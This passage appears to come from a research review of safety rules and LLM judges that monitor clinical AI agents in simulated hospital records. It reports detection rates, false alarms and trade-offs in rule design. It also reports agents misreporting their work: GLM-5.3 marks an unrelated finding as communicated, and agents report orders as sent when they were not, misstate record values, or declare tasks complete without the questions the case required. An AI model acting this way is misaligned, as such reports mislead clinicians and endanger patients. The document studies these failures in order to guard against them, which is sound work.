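The rules mostly checked where a statement came from, but many wrong statements had a valid source. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes that contained one, whether or not they then made a high-severity error. Of the high-severity errors in written statements, 58% cited that document. The agents had usually found the relevant information but misjudged it.

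A transfer letter that is genuine, current and about the right patient passes every rule about sources, even if it lists the wrong lung. A rule could block this error only by determining which document was correct, and none of the 11 rules did that.

The rules worked better when an error created a mismatch that a program could detect. In one case, a CT scan showed a blood clot in the lungs that nobody had communicated. GLM-5.3 added a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray to the summary and marked it as communicated, which could have suggested that someone had already communicated the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent removed the entry and asked staff to communicate the clot.

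Eminovic and colleagues replaced the checker, Gemma-4-31B, with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents, but this did not solve the problem. The error rate changed by +2.1 percentage points (−4.3 to 8.4), and 28% of the blocks were justified, compared with 32% before. The misleading statements may look well supported to any reader of the same documents. However, the test covered only two agents and a single run, so a moderate benefit from a more capable checker remains possible.

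Even without a misleading document, agents with permissions only made a high-severity error in 14.9% of episodes, compared with 25.0% when there was one. More than half of all high-severity errors occurred when an agent reported a task as complete, often without asking a question that the case required. A check on what the agent writes can easily miss this omission.

Rules may work better in prescribing, where drugs, doses and laboratory results have codes and numbers that a program can compare. But they still depend on the record being accurate. If an agent accepts a mistaken note that a patient has tolerated penicillin, the allergy rule will allow the prescription.

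### Whether language models notice unsafe orders

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested rules and language models on orders in a simulated record system called MedAgentBench. She started with 193 correct sequences of actions and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six language models judged whether each sequence was safe, and a separate rule-based program checked the same sequences against the full record.

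| Inserted error | Rules | Majority of the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Order reported but never sent | 100% | 90% |
| Value misreported | 70% | 35% |
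| All 416 errors | 71% | 87% |

The rules and the judges missed different errors, and together they detected 97% of all errors. No rule covered wrong codes, so the rules caught none of those errors, while the judges caught them all. The judges were worst at noticing that an agent had misreported a value from the record. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, the judge's explanation mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record.

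Rules look far more effective in Ghafouri's test than in the Charité simulation, but the two tests differ. Ghafouri inserted one artificial error at a time, and her rules checked for several of those exact error types. In the Charité simulation, the agents made their own errors, and the study measured how many remained after the agents had a chance to revise. Ghafouri measured only detection, so her results don't show whether a warning would have led an agent to correct the order.

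The judges' performance depended more on what they could read than on their instructions. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct sequences as unsafe and couldn't distinguish correct sequences from those with errors that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the agent's actions, the record system's responses and the agent's reasoning, they flagged 6% of the correct sequences, and they flagged faulty sequences about 75 percentage points more often than their correct counterparts. Including the reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges less likely to notice misreported values.

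Training a model on medicine didn't guarantee better judgement either. MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma, failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges flagged all nine.

When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of sequences were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, rising to 63% if 5% were faulty. Her data don't allow a comparable calculation for the rules, because sequences counted as correct only if they passed the rule checker. The study therefore gives a 97% detection rate but no fair estimate of how often the combination would block a correct order.

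### How broad the rules should be

Broader rules could catch some of the errors that the Charité rules missed. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with another source, requiring agents to express uncertainty when sources disagree, and asking a person to confirm before a task is closed. A rule about conflicting sources would have stopped an agent from copying the wrong side from the transfer letter. But real records contain many outdated diagnoses, old drug lists and copied notes, so the rule would also block many correct entries.

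The burden of those blocks depends on who has to resolve them. An agent can often resolve a block by opening another document. With both safeguards, the average time per episode rose from 25 to 30 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 348 to 481 seconds for Qwen3.8-27B, which ran on a local server. If every block goes to a clinician, each one adds another alert of a kind that clinicians already override most of the time. If an agent stops trying after repeated blocks, as MiniMax M3 did with its summary, a patient could miss a drug they need.

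A sensible compromise is to use narrow rules to block actions and broad rules to require another step. A narrow rule might forbid the cancer drug cetuximab when a patient with metastatic colorectal cancer has an activating KRAS mutation, an example from Zheng and colleagues. A program can check this from the drug, the diagnosis and the genetic result. A broad rule might require the agent to find a recent creatinine result, consult a second source or ask a clinician before it continues.

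Zheng and colleagues also separate hard contraindications from softer norms. A clinician, but not the agent, could authorise an exception to a norm, for example when no standard treatment remains, and the system would record the clinician's name and reason. Reviewers could later use these records to find rules that are too broad.

A hospital would have to test the rules with the agent it plans to use. At the Charité, the same 11 rules produced 35 blocks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, four of them justified, and 15 with Gemma-4-31B, 11 of them justified. Rules that are worth using with one agent may mostly block another without justification, so the hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.
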